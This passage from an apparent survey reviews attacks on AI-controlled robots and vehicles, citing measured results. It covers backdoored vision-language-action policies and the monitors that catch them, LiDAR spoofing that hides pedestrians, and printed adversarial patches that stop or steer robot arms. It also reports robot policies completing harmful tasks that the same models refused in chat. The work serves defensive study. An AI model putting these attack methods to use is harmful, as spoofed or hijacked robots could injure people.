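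Retraining works much better when the defender knows the trigger. *TMT* (2026) recorded what a backdoored policy did in normal scenes and trained a copy to do the same when the trigger was present. Task completion under three attacks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and performance in normal scenes changed by at most 2.2 points. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a repair that needs only clean data, but it applies to the projector rather than the encoder.

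### Watching the model while it runs

A monitor can look for unusual internal activity without knowing the trigger. TMT's monitor learns from normal runs what the vectors entering the language model look like and how they change from layer to layer. The table shows the share of triggered runs that five detectors caught on unfamiliar tasks, with false alarms on normal runs in brackets:

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
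|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% (0.6%) | 83.4% (8.6%) | 73.6% (0%) |
| TrustVLA | 100% (0.6%) | 18.0% (50.9%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| ReDiffuser | 100% (4.0%) | 15.1% (0.3%) | 22.8% (0%) |
| STRIP | 22.6% (0%) | 4.0% (0%) | 0.8% (2.0%) |
| DeDe | 0.6% (3.4%) | 2.0% (6.9%) | 0% (0%) |

DeDe was originally a detector for encoders. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small image region that drives the robot's behaviour. This may explain why it caught only the attack that uses a plain visual patch. On a real robot arm, TMT caught every GoBA run without a false alarm, but so did RND, a much older method.

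TMT's advantage on unfamiliar tasks depends on first detecting an attack on a familiar task, because it uses that attack to choose which layers to monitor. Without this step, it detected only 15.2% of DropVLA runs. On average, its DropVLA alarms came almost six decisions after the trigger, which may be too late to stop a robot from dropping something.

Briglia and colleagues tested a similar monitor on their code backdoors. In one model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and raised false alarms on 9.9% of clean ones. In another, it caught all 500 triggered inputs, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. It could usually identify the trigger word too. The monitor examines internal vectors at run time and can raise an alarm only once someone uses the trigger, although the paper describes this as inspecting the model's executable logic. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker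 could weaken the signal the monitor relies on. An automatic check of the *computation graph*, the list of operations a model performs, could in principle find such code before use, but they didn't test one.

Syeda and Elmahallawy's results are also mixed. STRIP, which checks how a model's output responds to disturbed inputs, caught one of the twelve attack-dataset combinations they report. A test for shifts in the robot's actions flagged every attack on the small policy but missed their own backdoors on the larger OpenVLA.

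### Has this happened?

The known incidents on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, involve ordinary malware. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The main campaign hid a remote-access program in model files and later changed the template that formats users' prompts, a change that a signature on the original version would not have covered.

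ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case from that month, in which fake models stole passwords and keys by running their own code when loaded. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor also relies on code that runs when a model is loaded. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the investigators found no sign of real victims.

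These cases show that attackers already upload files to model-sharing sites and that people download them. They provide little evidence about how common backdoored encoders are, because a malware scan would not find behaviour hidden in an encoder's weights, and a user would have no reason to report a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

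## How well does sensor spoofing work?

In sensor spoofing, an attacker sends a false physical signal to a sensor that is working as designed. This requires no access to software, whereas tampering with an encoder requires getting a file into the product. The best evidence is for LiDAR, the laser rangefinder that most self-driving taxis carry. In tests at up to 60 km/h, researchers hid a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR until the car was about 20 metres away. Making a chosen fake object appear is much harder on newer sensors. Many attacks on other types of sensor work on the sensor alone but would have little effect on a complete vehicle, because later stages filter out the error.

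### The assumption behind LiDAR

A LiDAR fires short laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. If a reflection arrives after a time Δt, the distance to the surface is

d = c · Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. The result is a *point cloud*, a set of points in three dimensions, in which software looks for cars and people.

The calculation assumes that the arriving light is the sensor's own pulse, reflected directly from an object. An attacker who sends similar light can add points where there is nothing (*injection*) or scatter the points of a real object so that the software no longer detects it (*removal*). Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that such attacks need no contact with the sensor and don't interfere with its digital data. Encrypting or signing that data would therefore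 not stop them, because the measurement is already false.

### From fake points to a fake car

Researchers first spoofed a LiDAR in 2015 by relaying its own pulses back to it, but this method could only create fake objects farther away than the attacker. Later attacks could place points closer than the attacker. In 2019, Cao and colleagues tested whether such points could deceive the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. At first, the software never detected their fake walls and other shapes as obstacles, probably because the fake points covered too narrow an angle.

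The researchers then used their full access to the detector to search for arrangements of points that it would misread. Arrangements of 60 points produced a fake obstacle a few metres ahead of the car about 75% of the time, whereas a real car at that distance produces around 2,000 points. So few were enough because Apollo flattened the point cloud into a grid and lost information about height, so the detector counted reflections from the ground as part of the obstacle. In one case, 20 fake points became an obstacle of 283 points.

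In Apollo's simulator, the fake obstacle made a car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second and kept another car waiting at a green light. But the simulator didn't model the physics of driving, and the test data were 300 frames from one 30-second recording. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that their results could not show how well the attack would work on a road.

### What changed with newer sensors

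Almost all the early work used a single LiDAR model, the VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to draw a whole car without exploiting any flaw in the detector. But of the seven models on which they measured injection, they could produce a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16.

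Two features of newer LiDAR sensors account for most of their resistance to spoofing. With *timing randomisation*, the sensor fires at slightly unpredictable moments. An attacker who misjudges the timing by ten nanoseconds misplaces a point by 1.5 metres, so the points meant to form a fake car scatter. With *pulse fingerprinting*, the sensor gives its pulses a pattern and rejects light that lacks it. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

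Sato and colleagues estimated the effect on object detection by adding the timing errors they had measured to simulated point clouds of a fake car. Without randomisation, injection succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against five detectors. With randomisation, the average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%. The protection also depended on the detector's training. Two versions of one detector, trained on different data, still reported the fake car 90% and 100% of the time, and both would report a car from as few as ten scattered points.

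To remove real points, the attacker only has to scramble the measured distances rather than create a chosen shape, which is possible without knowing when the sensor will fire. This worked well on three of the five newer sensors. One exception uses an unusual wavelength for which the researchers had no suitable laser, so its result is weak evidence that it resists the attack. The other uses fingerprinting, and the attack removed only about 100 of its points. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

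In the simulations, fingerprinting reduced the success of removal attacks by 63% on average but the success of injection attacks by only 3%. About 100 false points can be enough to make a sensitive detector report a car, but changing 100 points is rarely enough to hide one. If a developer makes the detector less sensitive to avoid detecting objects that aren't there, real objects become easier to hide.

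### Tests at driving speed

Earlier physical tests had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper from 2025, tried to hide a pedestrian from a car that a person drove along a private road. Their equipment tracked the car from up to 110 metres away. They tested one newer sensor without fingerprinting, and another with fingerprinting against which they used a modified attack. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attacked car travelling at 60 km/h:

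| Distance to pedestrian | Newer sensor, no attack | Newer sensor, attack | Fingerprinted sensor, no attack | Fingerprinted sensor, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

With the first sensor, the attack almost always stopped the detector from finding a pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres away, whom it always found otherwise. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at that distance probably couldn't stop in time.

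For the fingerprinted sensor, the attack made a large difference beyond 30 metres but none between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without an attack. The paper attributes the lower success at close range to the attack equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the sensor's pulses. The detector's high miss rate without an attack also makes the close-range results hard to interpret.

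The same study tested a vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it hit the car. Under an injection attack, it stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. These tests used an older LiDAR and speeds of 5 km/h for removal and 15 km/h for injection. No published test covered here combines high speed, a newer sensor and self-driving software. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but note that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences.

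### Can the sensor defend itself?

Sato and colleagues recommend stronger randomisation and fingerprinting, but more complex fingerprints need more laser light, which eye safety limits. They also suggest that vehicles check whether a sensor is still usable and slow down if it is not. Removal attacks scramble the point cloud in a distinctive way, so a vehicle should be able to notice that something is wrong.

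Recovering the hidden scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the scrambled cloud is close to random noise and its false points look the same as real ones. Its method therefore uses the full waveform of the returning light, which an ordinary point cloud no longer contains.

Some attacks avoid these defences because they send no light of their own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to add and remove objects in LiDAR data, which triggered hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware. A mirror returns the sensor's own pulse, so the light has the correct timing and fingerprint even though it comes from the wrong direction. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes software that removes the resulting phantom points and that worked on a real sensor with settings chosen in simulation. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025)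 reports that attackers can instead use electromagnetic interference to disturb a LiDAR's internal circuits, even in sensors that have passed strict compatibility tests.

Vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on this process meant to push a robot out of its lane. The attack assumes that the robot follows a known route and has no other positioning sensor. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, made such attacks work better in cities and buildings, where many surfaces usually help a robot locate itself. They also showed that motion sensors, which most such vehicles already have, can reveal the attack and reduce the resulting error.

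### Cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors and microphones

The evidence for other sensors is less precise. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, covers 121 papers. It assesses which attacks are feasible but does not compare their success rates.

Cameras are designed on the assumption that the light reaching each pixel comes from the scene and that the lens is steady. Researchers have used lasers, infrared light and projectors to create false objects or make software misread traffic lights. Drones that use a downward-facing camera to hold their position can drift when someone projects a pattern beneath them. Sound can also disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the image. Aiming light at a moving camera is difficult, and nearby objects are harder to disguise because they fill more of the picture. The review's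 list of defences at the sensor level includes none for cameras. Protection comes mainly from later checks, such as comparing successive frames for consistency. Some cars also warn the driver when their cameras malfunction.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, which it treats as coming from satellites. A spoofer can imitate these signals and gradually overpower the real ones, so the calculated position drifts rather than jumps. In the most developed attack on cars, false positions pushed a vehicle off the road even though its software combined several sensors. The attack exploited moments when the software gave the satellite position more weight than more reliable readings. Spoofers can often control the false position only to within a few metres, while a car's position must be accurate enough to identify its lane. Hardened receivers compare signals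 from several antennas or check the position against motion sensors.

Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation from the movement of tiny mechanical parts. Sound at the right pitch can make those parts vibrate, so the sensor reports motion that didn't happen. Drones are especially vulnerable because they use these readings hundreds of times a second to stay level. But Zhang and colleagues consider the attacks limited in practice, because they require close range and careful alignment, and depend on how the manufacturer mounted and shielded the sensor. Some flight controllers also have several motion sensors that resonate at different pitches, so the same sound is unlikely to disturb them all equally.

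Microphones are designed on a similar assumption, that audible sound is what moves their membrane. Researchers have used ultrasound and laser light to make voice assistants register commands that people nearby could not hear. These attacks deliver an instruction instead of a false scene, so they resemble prompt injection more than misperception. The review by Zhang and colleagues does not cover microphones, which cars and drones rarely use to navigate.

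### What happens to a false reading inside a vehicle

A conventional self-driving car processes sensor data in stages. It detects objects, combines the results from different sensors (*fusion*), tracks each object over time, predicts where it will go and plans a route. Zhang and colleagues drew a graph for each attack, showing which errors lead to which others and under what conditions. How far an error gets through these stages depends largely on how precisely the attacker controls it, how many consecutive frames it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears.

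Sensor fusion stops many attacks on a single sensor. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera may still show the pedestrian. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review had been tested against fusion, so the success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on vehicles that combine sensors. Some attacks can defeat fusion by deceiving two sensors at once or by making the false reading outweigh the true one.

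Trackers filter out brief errors. A tracker keeps an object in its record when a detection is occasionally missed, so an attacker who wants to hide something has to hide it in frame after frame. One study in the review found that keeping a false prediction going for six frames was much harder than causing it once. The driving tests show that removal by laser can keep an object hidden across frames, which makes it more worrying than attacks that succeed only occasionally.

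A fake object also has to be close enough to force a reaction, and fooling a LiDAR takes the most convincing points at close range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating a fake car within five metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. However, tracking and prediction can enlarge an error as well as suppress it. If a false object farther away seems to be moving, the prediction stage may place it in the vehicle's path a few seconds later and cause the vehicle to brake, though the error has to be both steady and precise.

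Other attacks fail because of software details that researchers left out of their tests. Several studies attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is near and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for one that is hardly moving. One published attack relies on false predictions about a parked car, which Apollo would not have made. Errors such as a misread sign or a delayed detection cause a crash only in particular traffic situations.

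Errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position spread more widely, because detection, prediction and planning all depend on that estimate. In one demonstration on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimated position by less than a metre, and the software then predicted that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. This was a single chosen example, so it shows that a small position error can alter the software's predictions, but not how often an attacker could exploit this.

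The graphs are based on expert judgement. Fifteen specialists each checked a graph for a paper they knew well, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every measure of correctness. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs are more useful for identifying what an attack needs than for predicting how often it will succeed.

### Why training cannot recover the truth

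In the attacks on images and encoders, the sensor, S, reports the scene or the file correctly and the error arises later. Better training of the encoder, E, could therefore help in principle. Spoofing changes the output of S itself. Let u be the attacker's signal, w₁ the aisle with a worker in it and w₀ the empty aisle. A perfect spoof achieves

S(w₁, u) = S(w₀)

The limit on what training the language core can achieve then applies to the encoder and the projector too.

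The same point holds when readings are noisy. Suppose a reading *r* is equally likely from an empty aisle and from an attack that hides a worker. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | r) / P(empty | r) = [P(r | attack) / P(r | empty)] × [P(attack) / P(empty)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the reading does not change the odds. Since attacks are rare, even an ideally trained core would conclude that the aisle is empty.

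A second sensor that the attacker has not reached can change the odds that a worker is hidden. If it is 90 times as likely to report a worker when one is present as when none is, its report multiplies those odds by 90. Earlier frames can also help, because a worker who was in the middle of an aisle a moment ago can't have gone far.

Real spoofs are also imperfect. When Sato and colleagues drew shapes in the VLP-16's point cloud, each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres between frames, which a parked car wouldn't do. But a core can learn to use such traces only if they reach it. A tracker may smooth out the jumps, and a sensor that outputs only points has already discarded the waveform.

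### From cars to agents built on language models

The results about sensors carry over directly, but only to agents that have the sensor in question. A LiDAR, for example, reacts to false light in the same way whatever software reads its output. Many robots controlled by vision-language-action models rely on cameras and readings from their own joints, so the LiDAR results don't apply to them, but they also have no LiDAR to check the camera against. An agent that works only on a computer screen has no physical sensor to spoof.

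The results about what happens after the sensor carry over much less well to AI agents. Zhang and colleagues excluded vehicles built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) and vehicles in which one network does everything from sensing to steering. Such systems may have no separate tracker to discard a one-frame error and no fusion stage to correct a false reading using other sensors. A language model could in principle detect a contradiction that a conventional planner would miss, such as a person who disappears between two frames, but there is little evidence that current models do this reliably. In the drone simulations by Burbano and colleagues, the model did not correct its mistake even after repeated views of the landing site from new angles.

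*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that attacks on perception can lead to unsafe actions that no high-level check of meaning detects. It recommends adding a check of each planned action against physical constraints, although this check also needs accurate information about the surroundings.

A warehouse robot moves slowly and can stop within a short distance, which leaves more time for another sensor or a later frame to reveal the worker. But its low speed also makes it easier to target, and an attacker in the same building would not need equipment that can follow a car from 110 metres away.

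## Can a printed patch control a robot?

A printed patch can stop a robot from finishing its task, as researchers have shown in simulation and on real robot arms. There is less evidence for finer control. Researchers have shown only in simulation that an attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle. One study steered a real arm into a chosen action but measured the attack's reliability only in simulation. A patch works through its pattern rather than readable words, so a robot that ignores all written orders is still vulnerable.

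### From classifiers to robots

Tom Brown, Dandelion Mané and colleagues introduced patch attacks in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). The same patch works in many different scenes, whereas most earlier attacks altered a single image. When the researchers placed a printed patch next to a banana, an image classifier labelled the image a toaster.

A year later, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). The attack worked from a range of distances and angles, so an adversarial pattern could still work after it was printed and when the camera was moving.

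These classifiers only named what was in a picture, whereas a robot policy keeps receiving new frames, so it can correct a mistake or compound it.

### What safety training would a patch have to bypass?

Robot policies copy demonstrations that rarely show a robot refusing a task. Testing whether a policy has learned any caution is also hard, because a robot that fails a dangerous task may lack the skill to do it.

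*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing safe and dangerous tasks that need the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one version and on a stovetop in the other. If it manages the safe version but not the dangerous one, caution is a more likely explanation than clumsiness.

The researchers trained four policies on safe demonstrations only. As the policies improved at the safe tasks, they also got better at dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. It reached the point just before the harm in 61% of the dangerous runs, so many of its failures came from a lack of skill rather than from refusal.

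Chen and colleagues then ran π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction and harmless stand-ins such as a baby mannequin. They compared ordinary training with training that also included refusals, in which the robot approaches the object and then returns to its resting position. The table shows how often the robot completed each task:

| Task | Safe version, ordinary training | Dangerous version, ordinary training | Safe version, with refusals | Dangerous version, with refusals |
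|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Refusal training therefore works, at least for hazards like those in the training data. The demonstrations came from the same kind of paired scenes as the test, so the result doesn't show that the robot would refuse an unfamiliar hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose two versions looked and sounded almost alike. The paper concludes that the policies had partly learned surface patterns.

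Policies without such training don't respond to harmful intent either. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave two policies ordinary kitchen tasks with a harmful or harmless reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. These policies output only movements, so they can't refuse in words. π0.5 completed 95% to 97% of the tasks with harmful reasons and 97% of those with harmless ones. OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 runs that included a reason, whether harmful or harmless, because the extra sentence disrupted its performance, so its failures don't show that it is safer.

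The same study suggests that training a model to control robots weakens its internal distinction between harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using a model's internal vectors. For implied harm, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on the vision-language model behind π0.5, but about 0.2 lower on π0.5 itself. Part of the higher score may reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well. But vocabulary can't explain the drop, because both models received the same instructions.

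In some robots, a general vision-language model controls movement by calling tools. Such a model has usually had safety training in chat, but that training carries over poorly to controlling a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve of these agents in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as one where the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When they controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Harm was most common when only the image showed the hazard. The paper also tested eight vision-language-action models, which almost never refused. They caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks, and training them to do so increased the harm.

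*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found the same gap on a real two-armed robot. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the requests as text refused none in their 201 trials on the robot. Most of the tasks were harmful only through their consequences, so some of these failures may be due more to poor foresight than to weak refusal.

Training a policy to refuse a task at the start also doesn't ensure that it will stop the task halfway. In the study of safe stopping described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that some policies trained not to turn on a stove left it off when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but turned it on every time they took over midway. A policy trained with refusals like HazardArena's still finished the forbidden task in 11.6% of takeovers and caused a physical incident in 4.1%. The study's own training method, which teaches the policy to hold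 still, did better, with no recorded incidents, but it suits only tasks in which holding still is safe.

An ordinary robot policy therefore has almost no safety training for a patch to bypass. A patch that makes it fail has disrupted its ability to do the task. None of the patch studies below attacked a policy that had learned to refuse or halt, so it is still unknown whether a patch would undo such training.

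### Stopping a task in simulation

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first patches aimed specifically at these models. The researchers attacked OpenVLA, an open policy that controls an arm by choosing small changes in position and rotation and opening or closing the gripper. OpenVLA picks each change from 256 possible values, and a neighbouring value hardly alters the movement, so a patch has to cause large errors or keep causing errors from frame to frame.

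The tests used LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time. With a patch of random noise it failed 28.3% of the time, and with the strongest optimised patches it always failed. The random patch served as a control, because any unfamiliar object in view might confuse a robot. It raised the failure rate by only about five percentage points, compared with 76.5 for the strongest optimised patches.

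The study also gives two lower figures that are easy to confuse, 88.6% and 43%. In the simulator, the robot failed 88.6% of the time when the attack used a patch built from recordings of real robots to try to force a chosen movement. The paper calls this its "physical" setting, although only the recordings came from real robots. Another type of patch built from the same recordings made the simulated robot fail every time.

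The 43% comes from 100 trials on a real arm, across three tasks. The paper calls it an attack success rate in the results section but a rise in task failures in the introduction. It gives no failure rate for the real arm without a patch or with a random one, so the share of failures that the patch caused is unknown.

Later work shows that a random patch can do much more damage than it did in that first study. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested five policies in LIBERO, with 400 trials for each policy and condition. Three of them, FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are *world action models*, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table shows how often each policy completed its task:

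| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

FastWAM's success rate fell from 95.5% to 32.5% with the optimised patch, but a random patch caused more than half of that loss. Less than half can therefore be attributed to optimising the pattern. For the other four policies, the random patch accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the loss.

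*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between two related policies. On LIBERO's long, multi-step tasks, a random patch reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 91% to 80%, and an optimised one reduced it to 9%. The original OpenVLA's rate fell from 54% to 24% with a random patch and to below 1% with an optimised one. In the 2024 study, random noise reduced the same model's rate by only about two points on the same group of tasks. The patches in that study did not cover objects or the robot, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

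Optimised patterns did more damage than random ones in all these comparisons, so the attack is real. But a policy that loses 30 points to a meaningless pattern is also unreliable when nobody is attacking it, and a new poster on the warehouse wall might disrupt it.

### Stopping a real arm

The clearest hardware figures come from a different team with similar names. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch on an arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

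Chance can't explain differences this large. With 50 trials per condition, the 60-point fall in the bottle task has a rough 95% interval of 45 to 75 points. A bigger problem is that the study didn't test a random patch on the arm. OpenVLA lost 30 points to a random patch in Wu and colleagues' simulation, so part of the fall may have come from the presence of an unfamiliar object, though a random patch would have to be unusually harmful to account for all of it.

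The attacker also needs information from inside the policy, and the paper acknowledges that the method does not cover policies whose inner workings are hidden. The attacker sees only the start of a task, which is more realistic than earlier attacks that used a recording of the whole run. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 81% of the time under attack. When the attacker saw a much shorter part of the task, the rate fell to 59%. Both figures include failures that would have happened without a patch.

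These failure rates don't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. An arm that freezes raises the rate as much as one that throws its load across the room. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues report erratic movements of the real arm that could endanger people, but they don't count them. A patch that makes the warehouse robot stand still delays its work, while one that makes it fail to detect a worker could kill someone. All the tests here involved arms handling objects, and none measured whether a patch makes a robot hit a person.

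### Does one patch work on many policies?

A patch built for one policy is a much greater threat if it also works on others. Early evidence came from the 2024 patches, which worked on differently fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, but these all shared a base model. Jailbreak images also transfer well between nearly identical models and mostly fail on other models.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues built their patches using only FastWAM, then tested them unchanged on the other four policies. The optimised patch in the table did more damage to π0 than to FastWAM itself. These policies also produce their movements in different ways, so the patch can't have depended entirely on FastWAM's design.

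Attacks that stop a robot's task probably transfer better than jailbreaks because their goal is less specific. Almost any large enough error will make a robot miss a bowl, and the error can differ from one policy to another.

The transfer was uneven in ways the averages don't show. On tasks that varied the objects, the optimised patch cut Cosmos Policy's success from 100% to 7%, while a random patch left it at 100%. On tasks that varied the spatial arrangement, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 80% of the time with the optimised patch, compared with 88% with a random one. Some earlier methods barely transferred. One left OpenVLA-OFT's average success at 84.8%, less than three points below its average with a random patch.

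All five policies also worked in the same simulator, with the same kind of robot and cameras, so the study shows transfer between policies but does not show transfer from one workplace to another. It also reports that printed patches disrupted tasks on a real robot, although the main paper gives no success rates.

Some of the 2024 patches looked strikingly like the joints of a robot arm, which may point to a weakness that the policies share. Wang and colleagues suggest that policies see so few types of robot and camera view in training that they rely on the arm's appearance, so a pattern resembling a joint may mislead them about where the arm is. The researchers did not test this explanation.

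### Choosing which object the robot fails to handle

An attacker might want a robot to do most of its work normally and fail at one particular point. Liu and colleagues tested this in six simulated tasks in which the robot had to handle two objects. Moving the patch within the scene, without changing its pattern, shifted the disruption from one object to the other.

When the patch was aimed at the second object, the five policies completed only 10 of 300 tasks with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other. In most of the failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly (253 of 290 and 265 of 293 runs). In videos, most failures happened while the robot was handling the second object. The patches were less selective against π0, which completed the first part of the task in only 63% and 69% of its failed runs.

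These numbers fit the claim that the attacker can choose the object, but they would also fit a patch that merely slowed the robot down or made it gradually less accurate, since the robot would then also be more likely to finish the first part than the second. A better test would aim the patch at the first object and check whether the robot could still handle the second. The main paper reports how often whole tasks fail when the patch targets the first object, but not which part fails.

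The attack also depends on the patch's position. With the same patches in three other positions, the policies' success rates were between 50% and 91%. An attacker who cannot control where the patch ends up therefore has much less influence, even with a pattern that transfers well. The study reports no measurements of object selection on a real robot.

### Steering the robot into a chosen action

Making a robot do something specific is harder than making it fail. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues included attacks aimed at a chosen movement, but judged them mainly by how often the task failed. A robot can fail without making the movement the attacker wanted, so a high failure rate is weak evidence of control.

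Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured control more directly. They wanted the robot to perform a fixed action, such as staying still or moving forward, whenever the patch was in view. For each run, they calculated the percentage of steps that matched this action. The average over all runs is the *attack precision*.

In simulation, OpenVLA's movements matched the target action 25% of the time without a patch. A patch built with full access to the policy raised this to 82%, ranging from 61% to 99% across the four groups of tasks. An attacker who could only submit images and observe the resulting movements reached 67%, but needed a very large number of queries.

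The paper attributes this rise to the optimised pattern rather than the presence of a patch, but its baseline for attack precision has no patch. In the task failure tests, an ordinary-looking patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, compared with 100% for the strongest optimised patch. An ordinary patch might also make the robot hesitate more, which would make its actions match "stay still" more closely.

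Han and colleagues also tried a printed patch on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, because nothing else in the set-up changed. They also report that a patch made the arm wrongly move forward. However, they describe only one task and don't give the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that a patch can steer a real arm, but not how often it does.

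The chosen actions were also very simple. Staying still or moving forward is the same action in every scene, whereas hitting a particular worker would require the robot to find the worker and adjust its path. No patch in these studies produced such goal-directed behaviour. The backdoor attack GoBA does produce it, but only after someone has tampered with the policy. The warehouse robot could still injure someone standing in front of it just by moving forward.

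These patches are also harder for people to spot. Earlier patches tended to look like coloured noise, but Han and colleagues used an image generator to make theirs look like natural pictures. A worker who noticed one might see no reason to remove it.

### Errors that outlast the patch

Removing a patch restores the camera image but not the robot's position. By then the arm may be in the wrong place or have pushed something aside, and the policy has to continue from there. Wu and colleagues measured how often OpenVLA-OFT could still finish its task after a patch was removed.

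They let a patch affect the simulated robot for a set time, removed it and gave the robot the rest of its normal time limit. Any disturbance might make a task harder to finish, so they compared the result with several controls. One was a random patch. In two others, they added errors to the robot's movements that were as large as those the real patch had caused. The errors pointed in a new random direction each time in one of these controls, and always in the same direction in the other. The table shows how often the robot finished its task after about two seconds of disturbance:

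| Disturbance before removal | Long tasks | Tasks with varied goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Equally large errors, random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Equally large errors, one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The optimised patch did much more lasting damage than errors of the same size. On the long tasks, the gap between the patch and the errors in one direction was 51 percentage points (95% interval 38 to 62). The original OpenVLA also recovered less often after an optimised patch, finishing 3% of its tasks, compared with 42% after a random patch.

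The robot rarely did anything irreversible. No object left the work area in any run, and every failure was a timeout. On the long tasks, however, the robot touched its surroundings for an average of 8.9 steps after an optimised patch, compared with 3.9 after a random one. The errors caused by the optimised patch also tended to point in similar directions from one moment to the next. That consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the robot usually recovered from errors that always pointed the same way. Wu and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

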